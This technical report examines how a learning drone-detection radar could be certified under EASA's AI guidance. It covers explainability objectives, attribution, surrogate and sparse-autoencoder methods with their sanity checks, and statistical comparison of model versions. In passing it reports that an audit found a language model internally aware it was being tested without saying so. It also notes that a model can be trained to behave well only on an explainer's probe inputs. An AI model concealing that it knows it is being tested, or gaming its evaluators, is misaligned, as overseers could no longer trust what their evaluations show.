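Completeness is difficult to show. One approach EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into bands and check every combination. Seven conditions, such as distance, height, speed, size, rain, wind and the number of birds, with five bands each, make 5⁷ or 78,125 combinations. The invented test set has 10,000 tracks, so at least 87% of the combinations would be empty. Its 200 drones could fill at most 0.26%. Some combinations can't occur, and experts can merge others, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces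 to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) still calls producing evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use, so developers have to choose their own.

### Generalisation and robustness

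A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as it did on the data its developers had. EASA asks for bounds on this, meaning a limit on how much worse the model could be in service. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true miss rate ≤ miss rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of drones in the test. Version A missed 10 of 200, or 5%. For δ = 0.05 the added term is 8.7 percentage points, so the true miss rate is at most 13.7%. With 10,000 drones the added term would be only 1.2 points. Sharper formulas exist, but they share two assumptions with this one. The drones in the test must be a random sample of those that will come, and the model must be the same one throughout. Drift breaks the first assumption and online learning breaks the second. A bound for version A gives no limit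 at all for version B.

A robust classifier should not change its answer because of a little extra noise. It should also handle edge cases, which are rare in one respect, and corner cases, which are rare in several at once. For this radar, a small drone is an edge case, and it becomes a corner case if it is flying slowly through a flock of gulls in heavy rain. The developer may have to stage that corner case, because it could take years to occur naturally.

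### Nine objectives for explanation and monitoring

EASA treats explanation as a supplement to this evidence. In its 2024 concept paper, it describes explanation as impractical unless people already have confidence in the system's performance. But it acknowledges that the W-shaped process may leave the inner design of a complex model too obscure. EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 address this problem.

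Under EXP-01, the developer lists everyone, other than the end users, who will need an explanation at any point in the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. For the radar, that might be the manufacturer's data scientists, the authority's radar specialist, a maintenance technician and an accident investigator. Under EXP-02, the developer works out what each of them needs. EASA expects these needs to serve at least three goals, some of which are much more achievable than others.

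One goal is to establish a stronger link between input and output. If engineers can show that the classifier responds to the propeller pattern, they have reason to expect it to recognise drones that were not in the test set, since those have propellers too. Another goal is to detect residual bias, a skew the model has picked up from its data. If the developer flew all its test drones on dry weekday mornings, the network may have learned patterns specific to those conditions.

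The remaining goal is the absence of unintended behaviours, such as classifying everything above a particular car park as a bird. It serves the same purpose as structural coverage for conventional code, and it is by far the hardest of the three goals. An engineer who examines a thousand explanations may find the car park problem, but failing to find it doesn't prove it is absent. The objective doesn't specify how much searching is enough, so the developer and the authority will have to agree on that for each project.

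Under EXP-03, the developer identifies and documents methods that meet the explainability needs, either for the model as a whole or for individual outputs. For a whole model, EASA mentions pictures of what a network's filters respond to and inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For a single output, it mentions saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most, and simpler models that approximate the network near one input. EASA calls this list illustrative because it comes from image recognition, and a radar developer would have to adapt it. EASA's definition of explainability includes the word "reliable", but EXP-03 includes no test of whether an explanation matches what the model computed, so a developer could document a method thoroughly and still be misled by it.

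The next objectives concern the detector in operation. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how confident it is in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. This number is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 90% of the tracks the radar labels "drone, 90%" turn out to be drones. EXP-05 requires monitoring of the inputs to check that they stay inside the operational design domain. EASA wants this to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. Ten times the usual number of gulls, for example, may be a change the model never trained for, even if each gull flies at an ordinary speed and height. EXP-06 requires the system to monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries, and EXP-07 requires it to monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level. Under EXP-08, the system also records the results of all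 three monitors.

All three of these monitors could miss the change from version A to version B. The same kinds of track keep arriving, so the inputs look normal. The number of alarms falls, but output limits set to catch a flood of false alarms would not flag a decline. Confidence could stay high even on the drones that version B misses. The monitors are better suited to a frozen model in changing surroundings than to a model that changes while its surroundings stay the same.

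Under EXP-09, the developer provides the means to record and retrieve the data people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user. EASA intends these records to help the operating organisation monitor its own safety, the developer check performance in service, and investigators reconstruct accidents. It suggests complying by recording the sequence of inputs and outputs and the user's actions. For a detector that learns, engineers would also have to save the parameters, or enough information to rebuild them.

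### When the black box stays closed

EASA concedes that engineers may not always be able to see enough of how a model works to meet all the objectives, in which case someone may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. At the airfield, that could be a camera that checks slow tracks near the runway, or a rule that controllers never clear a landing only because the radar detects nothing. This is less of a loophole than it may seem, because a camera costs money and a radar is much less useful to the airfield if controllers can't rely on it when it detects nothing.

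EASA also limits how much may depend on machine learning. It will initially accept no model that learns from labelled examples if the software is at level A or B on the aircraft scale, which excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Air traffic management has its own scale from 1 (most critical) to 4, and the top two levels are excluded there. Models that learn without labels are restricted further, to level D on the aircraft scale or level 4 in air traffic management. EASA's reasons are that it has little operating experience with its own guidance and that nobody has yet worked out an acceptable way to show compliance with the most demanding objectives.

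Whether a detector falls within the cap depends as much on how people use it as on the detector itself. If the radar only prompts a controller to look out of the window, its software might be at level 3, which EASA would consider. If controllers clear landings because the radar has given no alert, the same software might be at level 2, which EASA would not consider. A system that groups new tracks by similarity, as the US Navy prototype does, might also count as learning without labels and fall under the lower cap. In any case, the 2024 guidance does not cover systems that learn in service.

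Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, seems to keep Issue 02's approach to explanation. EASA mentioned no change to the EXP objectives when it announced the new issue's wider scope. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on Issue 03's opening chapters, describes the same division between explanations for end users and those for engineers, certifiers and investigators. Neither source shows whether the wording of each objective is the same, so a developer should compare the two issues line by line. Issue 02 still matters most for the coming rules, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name it as the basis for those rules. The rulemaking was unfinished in September, when EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

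The change to assurance levels may matter more. Issue 02 rules out any reduction in level for machine-learning components. According to the essay, Issue 03 would allow a reduction of one level if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where failure could be catastrophic. An airfield that previously had no drone detection could make that argument fairly easily. It would have to repeat the argument for each new version, because a new version might be less safe than the one that qualified for the reduction.

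### The case for relying on performance alone

All of this assumes that looking inside the model is worth the effort. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that in medicine it often isn't. His article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, is the best-known defence of using accurate systems that nobody can explain.

London points out that doctors already rely on treatments they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. He adds that explanations in medicine are often wrong. Plausible theories about the body have led doctors to treatments that later proved useless or harmful, so a good explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works. Careful testing, however, can show that a treatment works without showing why. He also argues that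 a hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain would let some patients come to harm. He concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and that a general preference for explainable systems is unwarranted.

A saliency map that highlights the propeller pattern reassures certifying engineers because it agrees with what they believe about drones, just as a plausible medical theory reassures a doctor. The map shouldn't outweigh a bad test result.

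The third premise applies less well here, because testing can't confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Engineers usually want a catastrophic failure on an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. This is one reason DO-178C relies so heavily on reviews and traceability. A radar that has to detect 95% of drones is closer to London's medical cases, since a few thousand recorded drones are enough to measure that fairly accurately. London's argument is therefore strongest for the less critical functions, which are also the ones EASA's caps allow.

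London's argument is harder to apply to a system that keeps changing. His third premise depends on the product in use being the same as the one tested. Nobody needs to state this for aspirin, because the pharmacy sells the same molecule that was used in the trial and the manufacturer checks every batch. But version B of a detector has different parameters from version A, whose record comes from 10,000 tracks. London wants regulators to restrict machine-learning systems to the specific tasks for which someone has validated their accuracy, and by that standard version B has no validation until the engineers test it. His argument therefore supports offline updates if engineers properly test each one, but not a detector that changes between tests.

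A defender of online learning could argue for validating the learning procedure, which stays the same while the parameters change. This is consistent with the FAA's view that assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The evidence would have to come from many runs of the procedure, and one airfield over three months is a single run. If the manufacturer let the radar learn at 20 airfields and every resulting version passed its test, learning could still go wrong at up to 14% of airfields, at 95% confidence. Even this figure assumes independent runs, and these are not quite independent because a popular new drone would reach all the airfields in the same season.

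Manufacturers update influenza vaccines every year for new strains, and regulators accept the updates without repeating the large trials that first showed the vaccine worked. They can do so because the manufacturing process stays the same, and because they know which component is new and what it does in the body. This understanding lets them use evidence about last year's vaccine to support this year's, a benefit that London's argument leaves out. To treat version B the same way, engineers would need to know which parts of the network had changed and what those parts do.

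## Tools that explain a single version of a model

Engineers can't describe how an update changed a network until they can describe one version of it. Interpretability tools describe a version in three ways. An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, a surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network, and a feature view shows what the network computes between input and output. A developer can also build a model that people can read directly, which makes most of these tools unnecessary.

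### Attributions

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one output, such as the drone score for a single track, and returns a number for each input feature. The simplest uses the gradient, which is how fast the score S changes when feature xᵢ changes a little:

attribution of xᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the two weights, but for a neural network it differs from track to track. If the input is a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in an echo vary over time, software can colour each pixel by its gradient to make a saliency map.

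Gradients can miss an important feature when the score is already near its maximum. Suppose a strong propeller pattern has pushed the score to 0.99. A slightly weaker pattern would leave it there, so the gradient is close to zero, even if removing the pattern altogether would bring the score down to 0.10. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline x̄, such as a blank spectrogram, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input:

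attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions add up to the difference between the track's score and the baseline's score.

Shapley values add up in the same way but need no gradients. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a payout among players who earned it together, and the widely used SHAP software applies them to input features. Take one track from the invented airfield. Version A gives it a drone score of 0.20 with neither speed nor rotor modulation (the propeller pattern) known, 0.50 with speed only, 0.60 with modulation only and 0.95 with both. What a feature adds depends on whether the other is already known, so the method averages over both orders:

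speed: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.60)] = 0.325

modulation: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.50)] = 0.425

Together, the two features account for the whole rise of 0.75. Separately, they add 0.30 and 0.40. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the model has both, and the method splits it evenly between them.

The even split can hide a serious difference between models. One detector might score a target 1 if it has both features and 0 otherwise, while another might score it 0.5 for each feature it has. For a target with both features, speed and modulation each get a Shapley value of 0.5 in both detectors. But if a drone's modulation is too faint to measure, the first detector scores it 0 and the second scores it 0.5.

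When a feature is "not known", the network still needs a value for it, so the software fills the gap with values from a set of background tracks that engineers choose. The starting score of 0.20 is an average over that set. For the same model and the same track, a background of only drone tracks might give a starting score of 0.90, leaving 0.05 to divide between the two features. Some of the filled-in tracks may also be physically impossible, such as one that combines a bird's wingbeat with a speed no bird reaches. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, to more than a million for 20 features, so the software usually estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of them.

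Finally, attributions describe the score whether or not it is correct. If version A wrongly scored a gull at 0.95, its attributions would still add up.

### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map that highlights the propeller pattern is weak evidence if it would highlight the same pixels for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which computes relevance at a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the input, barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions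 were soon scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the input image.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like those of the failing methods, which suggests that those methods were largely tracing outlines.

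Later work supported the test but did not reproduce every result. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the weight test on images of two lung conditions, where guided backpropagation passed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the test to time series, which are closer to radar data, and cites a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the outcome depends on the data. A radar developer would therefore have to run the test on the actual network with real tracks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing as necessary for any explanation method. Passing isn't sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still show the wrong inputs as important.

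A harder test is to plant a fault and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The resulting network could sort empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the attributions correctly highlighted the background. The attributions were much less useful when the team flipped 10% of the training labels. The maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained on the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical. Wrong labels spoiled version B of the invented radar, so its saliency maps might look normal.

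### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that engineers train to imitate a complicated one, using the network's outputs as labels instead of the true answers. Some surrogates cover only the neighbourhood of one input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a track, runs the network on each and fits a simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

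Here f(z) is the network's score for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The output is a short list of effects, for example that each extra metre per second of speed lowers the drone score by 0.02 for tracks similar to this one.

The result depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose the network's score drops abruptly from 0.9 to 0.1 at 30 metres a second, and the track is moving at 25. A surrogate fitted to copies within 2 metres a second of the track's speed will show that speed has no effect, while one fitted to copies within 10 will show a large effect. Each describes its own neighbourhood reasonably well, but an engineer who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

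Engineers can also fit one surrogate, often a decision tree, to all the recorded tracks. They usually report its fidelity, the share of tracks on which it agrees with the network. This figure is misleading when targets are rare. Version A raised 288 alarms on 10,000 test tracks, so a surrogate that never reports a drone would agree with it 97.1% of the time. A tree with 99% fidelity would still disagree on 100 tracks, which could include all 40 small drones. Fidelity, like the detection rate, needs to be broken down by type of target.

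In the 2020 tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that LIME revealed the planted backgrounds about as well as the gradient methods did, and was no better than they were at revealing wrong labels. They also cite several demonstrations that people can manipulate attributions. LIME is vulnerable because its altered copies are artificial, so a developer could train a classifier to recognise them and behave well only on them. An authority therefore has reason to run the tool itself instead of accepting the developer's results.

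### Features inside the network

Between input and output, a network's units compute thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The easiest way to study one unit is to run all the recorded tracks through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. An engineer might label a unit "propeller" because its top 20 tracks are all quadcopters, even though those tracks are only 0.2% of the test set and the unit may respond to something else at more typical activation levels. One unit in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

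With a concept probe, the engineer chooses the concept first. To look for "flapping wings", they collect tracks with and without wingbeats, record the network's activations for each, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier defines a direction in the space of activations. Good separation shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. A method called TCAV therefore calculates the share of bird tracks for which a small step in that direction would raise the bird score. Both methods are limited to concepts that someone has thought of and has examples of.

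Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts without anyone naming them. They rest on the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, by storing each feature as a direction across many units. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations x as a long list z of mostly zero values, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

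A larger λ leaves fewer values above zero. Researchers then look at what activates each entry in the list and give it a name.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the entries correspond to anything real. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. At the airfield, any features the network uses to recognise small, slow drones would probably be rare.

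On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The near-random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model's answers. However, their directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn, and the editing score dropped to about 0.6 when the team fixed the directions completely. So the autoencoders do learn something, but a high score on these tests doesn't guarantee that they have found the network's real features. The team presents the result as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders as such.

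In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the detour may be unnecessary. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of one language model that about 90% of its neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In the image model with the cat-and-car unit, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. If this holds for spectrograms, radar developers could get a more readable network through design choices they might make anyway. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers also wanted to anticipate problems. A neuron's label comes from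 inputs already collected, so it is weaker evidence about a drone that nobody has recorded.

Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about describing models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

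*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to turn activations into text descriptions and another to rebuild the activations from that text. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful text, so these findings needed independent checks, which the researchers carried out. Both trained models start as copies of the language model under study, so the method would not work on a radar classifier without changes.

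### People looking for errors

A technically sound tool can still fail to help anyone find a fault. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants rejected most of the defective models, but mainly because they could see wrong breed names, not because of the attributions. They hesitated over the model that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended selling it.

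Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished faults that people suspect from faults they don't in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In a study with 200 people, saliency maps, concept probes and lists of influential training examples all failed to help those who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only the concept probes helped, and only for shortcuts visible in the picture. In separate measurements, attributions also pointed to shortcuts that the model did not use. An engineer who suspects that version A has a blind spot above the car park can test that idea with a probe, but saliency maps probably won't reveal the blind spot to someone who doesn't already suspect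 it.

More faithful maps only partly solve this. Developers usually measure faithfulness by blanking out features in order of importance and recording how quickly the model's predictions degrade, but the result depends on the blanking method. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by simulating the classifier, so that they knew the right explanation. Each input was a wiggly curve with a hidden peak or valley that decided its class. A heatmap marked the location of the peak or valley, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area in the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 people predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new curves.

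People with perfect heatmaps scored 69% on average, where guessing would give 50%. Those with 85% correct maps averaged 62.5%, and the other two groups 54% and 52.5%. The 69% average combines people who had understood the rule with others who were still close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect maps could name the pattern that the classifier used. They spent a median of about 12 minutes on the whole study, and an engineer with weeks would surely do better. But even these fully faithful heatmaps only showed people where to look, not which pattern to look for there.

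*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about a single patient. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may cover the diseased part of a lung, but that area contains both relevant and irrelevant details, and the doctor has to guess which ones mattered to the model. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues still saw a use for these methods in finding faults across many cases, but they recommended thorough validation instead of relying on explanations for reassurance about individual patients.

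Even if a map can't confirm a decision, it can give an operator reason to doubt one, as when an alarm's map highlights the echo from a hangar. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on a model, and others in which people relied on it more whether or not it was right. Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument for a controller with twenty seconds, because none of these experiments shows that people can reliably tell from an explanation when to doubt a model, let alone under time pressure.

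Replacing the heatmap with a sentence doesn't help if the decision is wrong. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) used language models to explain what a set of detectors had decided about 260 incidents. The author judged 46 of 50 sampled explanations faithful to the decision and its evidence. But the detectors were wrong about 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation for those incidents stated the wrong cause, because the rules required the text to follow the decision.

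### Models built to be readable

An additive model is a common kind of readable model. It works out a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

score = b + f₁(speed) + f₂(modulation) + f₃(height) + …

Each f is a curve that engineers can plot, and a detector would turn the sum into a probability with a fixed formula. The curves are the whole model, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. If the speed curve dips at speeds below 8 metres a second, an engineer can predict that hovering drones will score lower, even if the test set contains none, and order a test. Other readable models include short decision trees and lists of if-then rules.

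Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. Saliency maps also leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a picture of a dog. Interpretable models are also not necessarily less accurate. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial score that may use more than 130 factors. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

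The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse on raw signals such as images and sound. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data that already come as meaningful features, and the airfield is a borderline case. Speed and height are meaningful, and conventional signal processing can measure a strong propeller pattern. But if only a neural network can detect the faint pattern of a small drone, the readable model will depend on a black box at an earlier stage for the targets that matter most. London's defence of accurate black boxes would then apply. It doesn't contradict Rudin's proposal, which covers only cases where a readable model performs equally well. A developer can find out which case applies by building both models and comparing them on small drones.

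Another objection is that people may miss a model's errors even when they can read all of it. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people an additive model that predicted bicycle rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so that some of its curves were absurd. One showed demand rising in high winds. The participants knew that the model was imperfect, could see every curve and practised on 16 cases with feedback. When asked to pick out the ranges where the model was badly wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

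The participants' own predictions were off by an average of 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model's. But Kruschel and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the curves, so common sense and the practice rounds may explain part of the improvement. The results, which are preliminary, support Rudin to the extent that ordinary people found some real faults in about an hour, but those people also missed two out of three. A certification team that chose a readable model would still need someone to go through it curve by curve, much as reviewers go through conventional code.

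### What each family can contribute as evidence

Cima and colleagues divide explanation methods into those that describe the system and those that describe a single output. A certificate covers every track in the operational design domain, so attributions for single tracks are only examples. They support a much stronger argument if they lead to an experiment. Suppose attributions suggest that version A relies on rotor modulation. Engineers could take the recordings of 190 drones that version A detected, filter out the modulation, and run version A on them again. If it now misses 170 of the drones, the authority has a result that it can reproduce without having to trust the attributions.

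| Tool | Evidence it can supply | What the engineers should submit with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | A named feature affects the score on particular tracks | The baseline or background tracks, a random-weights test on this network, and a rerun with the feature removed |
| Surrogate models | An approximate rule from which to design test cases | Fidelity for each type of target, and the width of any neighbourhood |
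| Concept probes | The score is sensitive to a concept that someone specified | The example tracks, and the same probe run on meaningless concepts |
| Most-activating inputs and sparse autoencoders | Ideas about what the network may have learned | The tests that confirmed or refuted those ideas, and results from a randomised baseline |
| Readable models | The complete rule from features to score | Checks on how the system measures each feature, and a comparison with the best black box |

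A readable model comes closest to the traceability that engineers have with conventional code, because a reviewer can ask why each curve has its shape. EASA wants unintended behaviours ruled out, but the other tools can at best put an upper limit on how common they are. If engineers inspect explanations for 300 randomly chosen tracks and see nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that a given fault affects at most 1% of tracks, provided they would always recognise it. If they would recognise it only one time in three, the limit rises to 3%, or 300 of every 10,000 tracks. The test set contains only 40 small drones, so a fault that affects all of them could fall within that limit.

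## Tools that show what changed between two versions

Explaining versions A and B of the invented radar separately and then comparing the explanations can miss real changes between the versions or suggest changes that did not occur.

Explanations of two models can differ even when the models are nearly the same. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for surrogates made of if-then rules. A slightly different sample of training data can produce rules with a very different structure. Even with the same data, several rules may fit equally well if their features are strongly correlated. For example, if slow drones also tend to have weak echoes, one surrogate might split the tracks on speed and another on echo strength, although both imitate the same network.

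Different models can also have matching explanations. Speed and modulation had identical Shapley values in the two simple detectors described earlier, but only one detector could find a drone whose modulation was too faint to measure.

Surrogates can also make more errors than there are differences to find. If no bird newly raises an alarm in version B, the two versions disagree on 63 of the 10,000 test tracks: 6 small drones, 8 large drones and 49 birds. Two surrogates with 99% fidelity could make up to 200 errors between them, and engineers would have to find the 63 real differences among those errors. Studying the difference directly is safer, starting with the outputs.

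### Paired tests

The engineers ran both versions on the same tracks, so they can compare the results drone by drone.

| Invented results for 200 drones | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A detects | 184 | 6 |
| A misses | 8 | 2 |

The 186 drones on which the versions agree don't help to decide which version is better. McNemar's exact test therefore uses only the other 14. If the update had made no difference to the detection rate, each of those 14 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 8:

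p = 2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + … + C(14,6)] ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2 × 6,476 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.79

Here C(14,k) is the number of ways to choose k drones out of 14. An engineer who saw only this figure might conclude that little had changed, but two opposite changes have nearly cancelled out. All eight changes among large drones are gains (p = 2 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.008), and all six among small drones are losses (p = 2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.03).

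Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the engineers had treated the small-drone results (38 of 40 and 32 of 40) as two unrelated samples, Fisher's exact test would have given p ≈ 0.09.

How far the engineers can trust the 0.03 depends on why they tested small drones separately. If the requirement already set a detection rate for each size, they chose the group before seeing any results and can use the figure as it stands. If they ran the test only after noticing that small drones were doing badly, the figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose they had looked at ten separate groups, such as drones in rain or drones at dusk, each with six changed results, and the update had no real effect on any of them. Each group would have a 1 in 32 chance of all six changes going the same way, so the chance of this happening in at least one group would be 27%.

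A common correction multiplies the p-value by the number of groups, which here gives 0.31. But people who browse rarely know how many groups they would have found interesting. It's better to treat the loss of small drones as a hypothesis and test it on new recordings.

A paired test works on any kind of detector because it needs only the outputs and the correct answers. It shows which tracks changed but not why.

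### Negative flips

The six lost drones are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined a rate for them:

negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

For the invented radar, this is 0.06% of all tracks, 3% of drones and 15% of small drones, so a developer who reports only the 0.06% hides the problem.

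Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, where the old copy was right and the new one is wrong, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Replacing a much older and weaker network with one of these copies still produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

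Retraining alone therefore causes flips, and finding some in version B doesn't prove that anything went wrong with its data. To compare updates, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

relative rate = negative flip rate ÷ (share the old version got right × share the new version gets wrong)

When researchers trained a smaller network twice, this ratio came to about 30%, because images that are hard for one copy tend to be hard for the other. For all 200 drones in the invented test, it is 3% ÷ (95% × 4%), or 79%. This figure is rough because version B missed only eight drones, but version A detected six of those eight, so the two versions don't seem to fail on the same hard cases.

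Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues tried much the same method as Bansal and colleagues, penalizing errors on cases that the old model got right. On one collection of photographs the flip rate fell from 6.4% to 5.7%, but on another it rose from 7.8% to 11.1%. A penalty that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old network's on every image, with six times the weight on images that the old one got right, worked much better. It brought the first collection's flip rate down to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Starting from the old network's weights, as online learning does, did not prevent flips.

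None of this would have fixed version B, because the penalty depends on which cases the old version got right. The airfield's system would determine that from its stored labels, so a correct alarm that an operator dismissed would count as a mistake and the track would get no extra protection.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, since an updated model can also lose robustness that the old version had. The definitions apply to any detector with labelled test data, but Yan and colleagues' percentages come from photographs and may not hold for radar.

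### Rules for the places where two versions disagree

A list of 63 changed tracks is short enough to read, but a list of 6,000 is not. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) use a third model to describe such lists. They run both versions on all the data, label each case 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree, and train a decision tree to predict the label. Each branch that predicts a 1 becomes a rule for where the versions disagree, such as "speed below 8 metres a second and faint rotor modulation".

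They tested this on random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, using tables of data about loans, forest cover and electricity. They altered the second part of a dataset, then trained one forest on the first part and another on the whole dataset. When the alteration was a large, abrupt shift in the electricity data, 45 rules found 84% of the disagreements between the two forests. Requiring each rule to cover at least 1% of the records cut the number of rules to seven or eight, and these still found 82%. When the alteration was a little random noise, the rules found only 39% of the disagreements, but their overall accuracy was still 93% because the two forests agreed on most records.

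In the loan data, one rule covered applicants with high salaries who were over 129 years old. Rida and colleagues had shifted the ages themselves, so they recognised the cause immediately. Engineers who hadn't made the change would know from the rule where to look, but they would still have to work out the cause.

The invented radar is closer to the hard case. If a rule must cover 1% of the test tracks, it needs 100 of them, but only 40 are small drones. Even a branch containing only those 40 would have 34 agreements and 6 disagreements, so the tree would mark it "agree" and produce no rule. The engineers would do better to look at the rate of disagreement in each branch. The rate for small drones is 15%, about 24 times the overall rate of 0.63%. They should also train separate trees for losses and gains, because the label 1 doesn't show which version was right.

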